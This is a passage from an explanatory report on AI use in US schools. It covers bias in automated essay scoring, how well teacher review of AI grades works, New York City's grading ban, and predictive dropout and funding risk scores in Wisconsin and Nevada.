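Excluding very common words and words from the essay topic, 20 words typical of comments for English learners made up 4.9% of the words in ordinary comments. Adding the sentence about English learners raised that to 8.7%. For students described as Black, the share of typical words rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some rise was guaranteed because the researchers chose the 20 words for being more common in those comments, but the rises are too large and consistent to be noise. The rises were also often about ten times as large as the differences associated with the students' actual backgrounds. Names such as Lakisha or Juan had smaller and less consistent effects.

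The student described as an English learner got less help with the essays' arguments, even though the arguments had not changed. Not every difference in feedback is unfair, since a good teacher might well explain verb tenses to a student who is still learning English. But these students would get narrower lessons even if every score were right, and neither they nor their teacher would see the comments another student would have received.

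### English learners, disabilities and unusual answers

The best evidence on English learners in a US state test comes from short science answers. Guo and colleagues trained scoring models on answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. Human scorers had marked each answer from 0 to 2. For each question, the researchers built four training sets of the same size, containing only English learners' answers, only other students' answers, the natural mix of about 15% English learners, or half of each.

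They then compared the gap between the two groups' average scores under human and machine scoring. On the six questions with about 30,000 answers by English learners, the typical gap was 0.54 points both with human scores and with a model trained on the natural mix. On the five questions with about 1,000 such answers, it was 0.33 with human scores and 0.34 with the model. The researchers concluded that there was no bias when the training data was large enough.

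Those gaps are reassuringly close, but the statistical test behind the conclusion is weak. It counts questions rather than students, and with only five questions it cannot produce a significant result. Even if the machine had widened the gap on all five, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided 2 times in 32, or about 6%, above the usual 5% cutoff. The study also measured accuracy for all students together, so a model could be less accurate for English learners without this showing up.

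Results varied much more on the ten questions with only about 200 answers by English learners. A model trained only on those students' answers was right 54% of the time, compared with about 75% for the other models. It shrank the gap between the groups from 0.49 points to 0.14, but this did not make it fairer, because a model that gave every student the same score would close the gap completely.

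State essay engines are often trained on amounts of data between these two cases. If 15% of the students who wrote Texas's training essays had been English learners, as in California, the final models for each question would have been trained on about 380 to 1,220 essays by English learners. Essays also depend far more on a student's English than short science answers do, so the California result may not apply to essay scoring.

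There is less evidence on students with disabilities. Tan and colleagues tested comments for students described as having a learning disability, but none of these studies compared machine and human scores for students who actually have one. The label also covers very different students. One with dyslexia may misspell many words in a well-argued essay, while another may write two good sentences and stop.

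State scoring engines treat these two students differently. In Texas, the check for unfamiliar words would probably send the essay by the student with dyslexia to a human scorer, while very short or mostly copied essays get an automatic zero. These zeros are one possible cause of the state's odd third-grade results. If the bias checks by student group leave out unscorable answers, as the state's overall agreement figures do, they would miss a rule that wrongly gave zeros to one group.

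### Why bias against small groups is hard to detect

The standardized mean difference is the usual measure of bias against a group, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* includes it. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) adds that the data must include enough essays from the group. The number needed depends on the size of the gap and how much the human and machine scores differ from essay to essay.

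Suppose machine and human scores both have a spread of 1 and a kappa of 0.75. The differences between them then have a spread of √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a state needs

n = 7.84 × 0.71² / d²

essays from the group, each with a human and a machine score. The 7.84 comes from the 80% and 5% targets. If the state picks essays to reread at random, it has to reread far more than n to find enough from a small group.

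| Gap to detect | Essays needed from the group | Random rereads if the group is 10% of students | Random rereads if the group is 2% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98 | 980 | 4,900 |
| 0.10 | 392 | 3,920 | 19,600 |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 15,680 | 78,400 |

Texas can meet most of these requirements because its random sample has at least 30,000 answers per essay question. Its earlier check on held-out answers had as few as 376 for one question. About 38 of those would come from a group that makes up 10% of students, and a check that small would miss a gap of 0.20 more than half the time. If the state simply compared the gap measured in such a small check with the 0.15 limit, an engine with no true gap would fail about one time in five.

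Checking more groups produces more false alarms. A state that checks eight groups on 24 questions makes 192 comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about ten would look biased by chance alone. The state can look for groups that consistently score low across questions to tell real problems from false alarms.

A teacher has little chance of detecting bias from one assignment. If 18 of a teacher's 180 students are English learners, the teacher could reliably detect only a gap of almost half a point or more, and only by also grading those 18 essays by hand. Large errors are much easier to find. Kucia and colleagues needed only five essays to confirm the harsh grammar scoring, but 515 essays in one set and 1,460 in another to confirm that a model was 0.05 points too harsh overall.

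### What the proposed remedies can do

Changing the mix of training essays did not help much in the two studies that looked at it, although more varied essays are the most common suggestion for reducing bias. Variety does matter, because a model can be inaccurate about students unlike those it was trained on. In California, a training set split evenly between the two groups was no more accurate than the natural mix when data was scarce, and it made the score gap between the groups less like the gap in human scores. Gayed's model was trained on similar numbers of essays by Spanish speakers (52) and Korean speakers (56), but it scored the Spanish speakers generously and the Korean speakers harshly. Chinese speakers, who wrote the most training essays of any group, also scored below average for their band. Collecting more essays from everyone seems more useful than rebalancing a small set, but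 neither removes bias already in the human scores.

Hiding student details takes little effort and removes the largest measured effect on written comments. A teacher can leave the student's name, race and disability out of the prompt, and a district can ask a vendor whether its software adds such details from student records. The essay still shows the student's dialect and grammar, so hiding details doesn't prevent the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found. It can also remove useful information. Kucia and colleagues suggest that models may grade language learners' grammar harshly partly because the prompt doesn't identify the writer as a learner, while human scorers adjust their expectations. A reasonable compromise is to describe the assignment and the standard, for example "these students are in their second year of English", without describing individual students.

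The essay experiment showed that telling the model to ignore style is not enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a stronger method called activation steering. The researchers find the layers where the model's preference for standard English arises, then shift its internal numbers toward the dialect while it runs. This worked about twice as well as the best of the alternatives they tried, which included prompting and extra training. Steering requires access to the model's inner workings, so a vendor that runs an open-weight model could use it but a teacher using ChatGPT could not. The test measured how models continued a passage, so whether steering makes essay scores fairer is unknown.

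Correcting for a model's average error, as Kucia and colleagues recommend, works only if the error is the same for everyone. If a model scores grammar a full point too low for English learners but only 0.2 points too low for other students, adding 0.2 to every score leaves English learners' scores 0.8 points too low, and adding a full point makes other students' scores 0.8 points too high. Adjusting each group separately would fix the averages, but civil rights law may not allow it, and a fluent student still classified as an English learner would get points for errors the model never made.

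Reporting results by student group is the only remedy here that lets people outside the testing company see a problem. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends checking each group separately because overall figures are not enough. Reports should include the automatic zeros and the number of essays behind each figure, since a gap of −0.12 is weaker evidence with 40 essays than with 4,000. Reporting doesn't change scores, so it helps most when the state has said in advance what size of gap will make it retrain the engine or have people rescore the essays.

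Having people score some answers can correct individual scores if the answers the engine scored wrongly reach a person. A well-argued essay in a dialect may not trigger any of the engine's flags for human review. ETS also advises testing programs to train scorers to recognize their own biases, recruit scorers from many backgrounds, and show them sample answers that reflect test takers' different languages and cultures, including answers that are hard to score.

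States could make human rereading more useful by choosing some essays by student group instead of choosing them all at random. WestEd recommends this kind of oversampling. States already know which students are English learners or have disabilities. For a group that makes up 2% of students, a state could select 392 of the group's essays, without telling scorers why, instead of rereading 19,600 random essays to get about that many. At $1.25 to $1.70 per answer, the range implied by Texas's estimate of human scoring costs, this would cost less than $700 per question for each group. The sampled students would also get a human score.

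## What teacher review catches and what it misses

Most guidance on AI grading in classrooms leaves the final decision to the teacher. TeachAI, a project of the nonprofit Code.org that advises schools on AI, recommends this, and teachers who use the tools usually say they do it. A state can compare its scoring engine with human readers on thousands of essays, but only the teacher checks a class grade, and teachers check in very different ways.

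### Forms of review

Heather Van Otterloo, a middle school English teacher in Joplin, Missouri, reviews every AI comment before a student sees it and adapts it to "the kid that I know". *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that she now spends about half as long on feedback. For short pieces of writing, Jen Roberts, the San Diego teacher, first reads a paragraph and scores it from 1 to 4, then has a tool called Brisk Teaching score it on the same criteria and write comments. She copies the tool's praise into the student's work if she gave the paragraph a 4, and its criticism if she gave it a 2 or 3.

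In software for large college courses, it is common for instructors to review only a sample of the grades. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a tool for handwritten science and mathematics work. Instructors are expected to review every grade that the software marks as low-confidence and about 5% of the others.

A teacher can also release AI grades without checking them and review them only when a student complains. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a tool that could send a student a grade and comment before anyone had read them. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built it after returning from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. One student thanked him for an encouraging comment he had never seen. The comment was accurate, but Swanson removed automatic sending in April 2026 and now edits, approves or rejects every draft.

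### How much time review takes

Suppose a teacher has 150 essays and normally spends six minutes on each. The table assumes the teacher takes four minutes to score an essay and then edit the AI's comments, the software flags 30 essays, and ten students complain.

| What the teacher does | Hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Regrades every essay in full after the AI | 15 | 0 |
| Scores each essay, then edits AI comments | 10 | 5 |
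| Checks each AI grade for two minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Regrades the 30 flagged essays and 6 others | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Regrades the 10 essays that students complain about | 1 | 14 |

Teachers save time mostly by looking less closely at each essay. An adult takes about two minutes to read 500 words once, so a two-minute review leaves no time to compare the essay with the rubric or check the comments. Vendors also assume short reviews in their estimates. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper on a college grading platform, estimates a saving of 75 minutes for 30 students, assuming that grading takes five minutes per student by hand and checking the AI's work takes two and a half.

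Roberts partly avoids this trade-off because she still reads everything. She told Schwartz that "it's not the grading that takes time. It's the feedback", and that the tool cuts her grading time by as much as 70% to 80%. That figure is for practice paragraphs, and the saving would be smaller on a full essay, where reading takes more of the time.

The Pensieve estimate of 40% to 80% saved has a weaker basis. Its formula counts every correct high-confidence grade as one the instructor can skip, as if the instructor already knew which grades were correct. If five of 100 high-confidence grades are wrong, an instructor who checks five at random has only a 23% chance of finding any of them. Sampling is better for detecting whether a tool is too harsh or too generous with the whole class.

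### Whether teachers correct a wrong score

A teacher who checks an AI grade sees the suggested score before forming a judgment. That judgment may then be subject to anchoring, the pull of a first number, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece for both biases.

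Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with five answers marked right or wrong and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong, because the student had either four right answers and deserved an 8 or one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then entered a grade.

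| Grade the work deserved | Average miss, "colleague" gave the 5 | Average miss, "AI" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggested grade was too low, Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected it 22% less if they thought it came from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and background. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggested grade was too high, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no reliable difference.

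The suggested grade was three points off, and the teachers' final grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they had a checklist that gave the answer. They were worst at correcting grades that were too high. Anchoring on the suggestion probably doesn't explain all of this, since many teachers are reluctant to give a 2 whatever grade is suggested. Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested grade, so the results can't separate anchoring from that reluctance. A follow-up by the same researchers, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), includes a group that sees no suggestion and another that sees the AI's reasons along with its grade. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers but have not posted results.

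On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, but they still tended to defer to its harsh grades. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a graduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. The researchers suggest that a harsh grade made the AI look competent. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because they asked teachers to rate the AI only after grading, and teachers still rated it as less able than a human colleague.

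Language models tend to score strong students' work too low. Schwartz reports that when Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the Educational Testing Service had ChatGPT score more than 13,000 essays on a 6-point scale, its scores were about 0.9 points below those of expert raters for White, Black and Hispanic students and 1.1 below for Asian American students. If American teachers behave like the Greek ones, they will leave many of these low scores unchanged. They will also leave many generous scores for weak students, since the Greek teachers corrected those least.

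In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If teachers respond the same way, they would skim the essays whose scores the software presents as certain.

Software design affects how carefully people check AI suggestions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. A grading tool that lets a teacher accept a score with one click but requires several to change it creates the same problem. Its developer could leave the score blank until the teacher enters one. Warnings may also help a little. In a classification experiment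 outside education, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of people warned that the AI made errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. Noticing an error is easier than fixing it, though.

### Errors that teachers notice

The pilot of Colleague AI's grader shows which errors stand out in a real classroom. Nineteen teachers from four public districts and one independent school near Seattle used it in 33 classrooms, where students handed in 936 pieces of work. In the typical classroom, the AI graded about 92% of submissions.

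Teachers noticed errors that contradicted their own instructions. According to *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, a marine biology teacher set an assessment worth 10 points and found that the AI tool had scored some students out of 20. An engineering teacher saw it take off points for things not in the rubric. In an 11th-grade English class, students noticed the mismatch and asked why such positive comments came with such low scores. Of the 13 teachers who answered a survey, 18% called the feedback incorrect or misleading and another 24% called it vague or unhelpful.

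A score one point too low on a reasonable-looking essay does not stand out in this way, so a teacher who would have given a 4 has little reason to object to a 3. The pilot did not measure such errors because nobody graded the work independently. The paper also does not report how many scores the teachers changed. The teachers said they treated the AI's grades as a first pass, but they were volunteers describing their own habits.

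Teachers can also notice things that the software misses. Roberts finds that her tool can miss when an essay uses the same evidence twice or opens with a body paragraph. When Van Otterloo's students wrote about whether ketchup belongs on hot dogs, the AI treated one student's mention of "Chicago-style" as off topic. Van Otterloo understood the connection and taught the student to explain it. But teachers have to read the essay to catch these errors, and they may not do that in a two-minute check of the score and comments.

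Teachers also learn what to teach next by reading students' work. *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students' Work* (Allgood and Aniefuna, 2026) describes how Masheika Allgood, then a seventh-grade English teacher, used her own assessment of students' work to tailor her lessons to them. Teachers who spend less time reading lose some of that benefit, even if every AI score is right.

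### New York City's rule

New York City, the largest US district, has chosen to keep AI out of grading rather than rely on review. New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first AI guidance for educators on March 24, sorting uses into red, yellow and green and listing grading among the prohibited uses. The wording of the guidance is less clear. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* reproduces the red list, headed "What AI Will Never Be Allowed To Do In Schools". Its entry on assessments and grading begins, "The educator of record determines what a student knows," and adds, "AI-generated data is advisory only."

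Taken alone, those two sentences allow a teacher to get a suggested score from an AI and then decide the grade, but the heading and the press release suggest that this is not allowed. Reporters also differed in how they described the rule. Fordham (2026), in *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do*, wrote that AI could not play a role in grading assignments. Gould (2026), in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*, wrote that "assigning grades" got a red light, which would leave room for advice from AI.

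The district's policy for the 2026–27 school year is firmer. New York City Public Schools now tells staff that AI "may not be used for grading", and the policy page does not include the words "advisory only". But Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said in September that the guidelines for teachers had not changed. The safest reading for a teacher is that AI may not score student work, even to draft a score. The page does not define grading, so it is unclear whether AI may comment on an ungraded draft.

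A ban removes the anchoring problem, and it suits a district that does not yet know which tools grade well. Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reports that officials conceded in March that their review of AI tools covered data privacy but not bias or effectiveness in the classroom. However, students whose teachers would have used the tools well get slower feedback under a ban. A ban is also hard to enforce on a teacher with a private subscription, and the district has approved Brisk Teaching, the tool Roberts uses to score paragraphs, for a high school pilot. In Utah, a 2026 law bars schools statewide from using AI to grade student work.

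### Unions and labor contracts

Many teachers who use AI to grade say that review keeps them in charge. Swanson argues that software can propose a judgment but cannot take responsibility for one. Chad Hemmelgarn, the Ohio English teacher, told Schwartz that posting an AI's grade without checking it would be careless, and that not reading a student's big writing project would betray that student's trust.

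Union leaders such as Jeff Freitas in California fear that districts will use the time saved to enlarge classes. A teacher who used to spend 15 hours on 150 essays could get through 450 in the same time at two minutes each. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, warned in 2025 of "the machine, basically taking over from human beings". That July, the National Education Association voted to write model contract language on AI, including job protections.

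Few contracts mention AI so far. Sparks (2025), in *AI Is Changing Teaching, But Few Labor Contracts Reflect It*, describes these cases:

| District | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ithaca, New York | Talks broke down in 2025, partly because the union wanted a ban on replacing staff with generative AI |
| Orange County, Florida | Talks faltered in 2025, partly over AI language |
| St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana | The contract protects teachers from altered images and recordings of them |
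| Rockdale 84, Illinois | The 2024–28 contract creates a four-person committee to advise the board on AI tools and training |

Ithaca's negotiators did not want to restrict future school boards while the technology was changing so quickly. That is a fair reason to avoid a permanent ban, but not to avoid a limit that expires with the contract. Neither of the two signed contracts sets a rule for AI grading. The Rockdale committee could recommend one, but it only advises the board. A contract could protect students as well as jobs by limiting how many students a teacher has if the district expects the teacher to review AI grades.

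### Contesting a class grade

Students who doubt a grade need to know whether AI helped produce it. Swanson's administrator wanted AI use disclosed in the syllabus. Swanson advises teachers to write that AI drafts the grades and comments and the teacher reviews them, because families learn very little from "AI may be used." Students may object when they are told. Some of Van Otterloo's students thought she was being lazy, but they stopped complaining when they saw how much feedback they got and how quickly. A science teacher in the Colleague AI pilot asked students whether AI could grade all their work, and they all said no, because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions.

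The student also needs the rubric, the score on each part of it and a reason for each score. An AI comment may not explain the score. The marine biology teacher in the pilot found the comments fairly accurate but the points inconsistent, so a student could fix everything in the comment and still not know why the score was low. The teacher has to be able to explain the grade without citing the software.

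A person has to reread contested work. Swanson regrades it by hand, and has restored points a few times when the tool missed something because a screenshot cut off the page or the writing was too faint. Students told Swanson that the AI had made a mistake far more readily than they would have said a teacher had. Telling students that AI graded their work therefore helps, since a student who believes the teacher chose the grade may say nothing.

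If a family contests an AI grade, the teacher who approved it is not the ideal person to reread the essay, because they have already accepted the score. A colleague could grade a clean copy without seeing the score, as the human readers of Texas state essays do. This would take the colleague about six minutes and, unlike a paid rescoring of a state test, would be free for the family. Grades that are too high would still go uncontested, so the teacher could look for them by regrading a few uncontested essays from each assignment with the AI's scores hidden.

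## Predictive risk scores and AI ratings of student skills

Some school software scores the student instead of a piece of work, so a student who disputes the score has no work to ask someone to reread. Schools can eventually check an early warning system's graduation forecast against whether the student graduated, but no later event will show whether newer tools correctly rated qualities such as communication and collaboration.

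### From school records to a label

Early warning systems spread after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 led schools to collect more data on students. Two 2007 studies of low-income schools in Chicago and Philadelphia found that attendance, behavior and coursework could identify likely dropouts. By 2014–15, 52% of respondents to a federal survey had an early warning system.

The simplest way to flag at-risk students is a rule, such as a warning whenever a student's grade point average falls below a set level. According to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), a machine learning model may find patterns that school leaders don't know about, and a small district with too few past students to train a model can use data from other districts.

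Wisconsin's education department ran one of the best-documented systems, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. According to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the department trained a new model for each middle school grade every year, using past students whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. That model used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, absences, discipline, family income, race and school size.

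The model gave each student a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of graduating on time. The department set a cutoff of 0.785 with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Students below about 0.755 were labeled "high risk", those above about 0.815 "low risk", and those in between "moderate". About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate. School staff could log in to see the labels, and high school counselors mainly used them to decide which new ninth graders to help first.

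### Why most flags can be wrong

Graduating is much more common than not graduating, so even a fairly good model flags many students who will graduate. If 10% of 1,000 students will not graduate, and a model flags 70% of them and 15% of the rest, the results are:

| | Will not graduate | Will graduate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 | 765 | 795 |
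| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model is right about only 70 of the 205 students it flags, or 34%. A stricter cutoff might flag half of the future non-graduates and 5% of the rest. It would be right about 50 of 95 flagged students, or 53%, but would miss 50 students who needed help, up from 30.

Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The model in the table classifies 835 of the 1,000 students correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

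### Wisconsin's accuracy and error rates by race

Perdomo and colleagues compared the Wisconsin scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with whether the students later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk did, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. The scores sorted students reasonably well. When one student graduated on time and another did not, the model had given the lower score to the one who did not about 80% of the time.

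By the same figures, the high-risk label was wrong for nearly seven in ten students who received it. The Markup, a nonprofit news site that covers technology, concluded in 2023 that the algorithms didn't work and might be worsening how educators saw students of color. The researchers' conclusion about the same system was milder. The scores were useful for ranking students, but the label was a poor predictor of any one student's outcome.

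The findings on race also seem to conflict. Lieberman (2024), in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding*, reports that The Markup found the system was wrong about students of color far more often than about White students. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to the true graduation rates for non-White students. Both can be true when groups graduate at different rates. In 2019–20 about 94% of White students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. The numbers of flags below are invented, but the graduation rates are the real ones:

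| Per 1,000 students | Will not graduate | Flagged | Flags that are right | Future graduates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 60 | 15 (25%) | 45 of 940 (5%) |
| Black | 250 | 400 | 160 (40%) | 240 of 750 (32%) |

In this example, a flag is more likely to be correct for a Black student than for a White student. But among students who will graduate, Black students are more than six times as likely as White students to be flagged. If a flag lowers teachers' expectations, Black students bear most of that harm.

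If the high-risk label brings help, the Wisconsin scores had a different flaw. They underestimated every group's chance of graduating, White students' most of all. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk. All of these students scored low enough to be labeled high risk, so the order mattered only in schools that couldn't help everyone with that label.

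In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side expressed surprise that Wisconsin used race to predict students' futures. The student argued that the state should use such predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labeling children.

### Whether the label changed graduation

A high-risk label should prompt the school to help the student graduate, which would make the label less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing students just below the cutoff, who were labeled high-risk, with nearly identical students just above it, who were labeled moderate-risk. The comparison covered 1,888 students in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

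Students with the high-risk label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points. A gain of five points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would have required roughly four times as many students near the cutoff. The label is unlikely to have done much harm to the average student near the cutoff, since a drop of more than two points is outside the interval. The result is weak evidence about students far below the cutoff.

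The department recommended that schools help high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how schools should respond to a score or systematically collect data on the help that followed. So researchers cannot tell whether the effect was small because the help was weak or because many students got none.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all Wisconsin dropouts, and within a school, a student's test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation. They calculate that a state could choose which students to help using only facts about their schools and districts, and raise graduation by at least as much as it would with individual scores. This assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already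 very likely to graduate. They also warn that their argument may not apply in places less like Wisconsin, such as New York City. A counselor in one of those five schools would still have to decide which students to see first.

### The case for predicting

Schools that want to help students before they fail have to predict which ones will. Wisconsin's education department defended its system on these grounds, telling PBS Wisconsin that it used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present". A counselor with time for 205 of the 1,000 students in the first table would reach about 20 future non-graduates by choosing at random and 70 by using the flags. Without a model, staff rely on referrals and impressions, and schools rarely record how often those are wrong.

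The best direct evidence on early warning systems comes from two randomized trials. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade point averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* also reports that the system reduced course failure in this trial. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most students to graduation.

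The case for flagging students is strongest when a flag leads only to an offer of help. Helping the 135 wrongly flagged students in the example would then take some staff time, and a few might benefit from the tutoring anyway. The case is weaker when a flag affects a student's placement or discipline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) says such tools can direct scarce resources well if they support decisions instead of making them. It also warns that poorly tested tools increasingly affect students, and says states should require an impact assessment for high-risk systems.

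### Nevada uses the score to hand out money

Nevada made a risk score part of its school funding formula, which involves no counselor's judgment. Until 2023, the state counted every student eligible for free or reduced-price meals as "at risk" and gave districts extra money for each one. That count became a poor measure of need as federal rules let more schools offer free meals to all students. The Nevada Independent reports that a 2023 law, SB503, redefined the group as the 20% of students most in need of help to graduate.

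To identify at-risk students, the state used a model from Infinite Campus, the vendor that already kept its student records. The model weighs about 75 factors, including test scores, absences, household size and how often parents log in to see grades. It scores each student from 50 to 150, and a lower score means a lower predicted chance of graduating. Students at 72 or below, the bottom fifth, counted as at risk.

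Nevada's count of at-risk students fell from 288,000 to 63,000. The bottom fifth of the state's 485,000 students would be about 97,000, but the count leaves out English learners and students with disabilities, whom the state funds separately. Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools with nearly 4,000 students, went from about 1,700 at-risk students to 45. Its leader, Renee Fairless, told Lieberman that she was considering cuts to after-school tutoring and subsidized college classes.

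The state argues that funding a smaller group gives each student a useful amount of money. In 2023–24 it paid $198.7 million, or $3,137 per at-risk student. Megan Peterson, a deputy state superintendent, said the meals count would have left less than $200 to $300 each, too little to pay for any service. Spread over 288,000 students, that year's money would have been about $690 each, so she presumably assumed a smaller budget. Her general point still holds, since $690 buys far less tutoring than $3,137.

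Infinite Campus showed Nevada figures that put the score's accuracy at about 95%. About 19% of Nevada students have failed to graduate on time in recent years, so a model that flagged nobody would be about 81% accurate. The company's figure would be a clear improvement, but it is hard to judge without knowing the students' grade levels. The company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, told Lieberman that the score is less reliable for a third grader than for a ninth grader who has always attended school in the state. Dusty Casey, who runs a charter school covering all grades, said most of his school's at-risk money went to elementary students.

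Districts can see their students' scores, but the company keeps secret how much each factor counts, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. The company has published the list of factors and has removed race and gender, which were on the original list.

### Students who move in and out of the count

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, studied the Nevada score for the state's school funding commission. The model flagged 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of White students. Among flagged students, 60% scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other students. This is only weak evidence that the score works, because academic performance is one of its inputs. The researchers say the score targets money more precisely than a poverty measure would, but they assume, without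 testing, that it predicts graduation accurately.

They also compared the score with direct certification, which automatically qualifies children for free meals if their families receive certain public benefits. The total changed little from 2022–23 to 2023–24 under either measure, but the students in it changed much more under the risk score:

| Change in one year | Infinite Campus score | Direct certification |
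|---|---|---|
| Total count | −3.6% | −4.0% |
| Students who no longer met the measure | 27% | 12% |
| Students who newly met the measure | 30% | 9% |
| Washoe County's count | −36% | −7% |
| Douglas County's count | −43% | +1% |

Washoe, which includes Reno, told lawmakers that its at-risk money had fallen from $15 million to $10 million. A school can't easily hire a tutor with money that may be gone the next year. The formula also uses the previous year's count, and one charter school found that all three of its at-risk students had already graduated.

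Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group, says the formula punishes success because students who improve lose the money that helped them. That probably happened to some of the nearly 17,000 students whose scores moved them out of the flagged group. Others may have crossed the cutoff by a point or two without really improving, and nobody has published a breakdown. The cutoff is also relative, so the state will flag about a fifth of students however well they do. David Knight, who studies education finance at the University of Washington, suggested reducing the money gradually as scores rise, so that one point would no longer be worth over $3,000.

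The state has been slow to change the formula. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025), a 2025 funding law, SB500, barred any new measure from taking effect before the 2026–27 school year. A State Board subcommittee was still working on a new definition that October. In May 2026, Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* reported that the model was still in use and that the Clark County district, which includes Las Vegas, had lost $36 million in at-risk funding. The funding commission was due to discuss the issue on May 15.

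The group wants the state to switch to direct certification, which it says would cover 90,000 to 100,000 students. The percentages that Tanner and colleagues report imply about 150,000. With that many students, the current budget would give each one less than half as much, so the state would have to spend more or provide less help per student.

### Rating skills beyond letter grades

Some schools have replaced letter grades with ratings of students' progress in skills such as communication, collaboration and critical thinking. The Mastery Transcript Consortium, a nonprofit with 400 public and private member schools, developed a transcript without grades for college applications. Legend.org, a New York company, bought it in July 2026 and is building AI tools to help teachers make the ratings.

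The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes a plan in which teachers will upload papers, exams, artwork and recorded presentations, and the AI will compare them with state, school or teacher standards. Co-founder Matt Sornson said models can analyze a speaker's tone of voice, posture and eye contact to rate communication. For artwork, the AI could assess composition, use of materials and originality. He said the AI makes a first pass and the teacher always chooses the final rating.

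Educators and researchers are still developing indicators for the softer skills, so nobody can yet have shown that the software measures them. To show it, several trained people would have to rate the same recordings independently and agree with one another, and the AI's ratings would then have to match theirs. The ratings would also have to be consistent across tasks, since a student who presents well on a favorite topic may struggle with another.

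Eye contact and posture are risky indicators of a student's skill. They vary with culture, disability, shyness and camera position, and a student can explain an idea clearly while looking at notes. Developers could test for this much as researchers test essay graders, by having different people deliver the same script and checking whether the ratings change.

Giving teachers the final say may be a weaker safeguard for AI ratings of student skills than for grades. The Greek teachers who only partly corrected wrong suggested grades had a checklist that gave the right answer, but teachers judging collaboration have no such checklist. Schools could have teachers rate some students before seeing the AI's rating, which would prevent anchoring and show how often the two agree.

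## AI in lesson planning and in messages to students and families

Teachers use AI far more often to prepare lessons and write messages than to grade. Worksheets and emails to parents rarely get a second reader, as an essay can, so errors are found only if the teacher, a student or a family notices them.

### What lesson-planning tools produce

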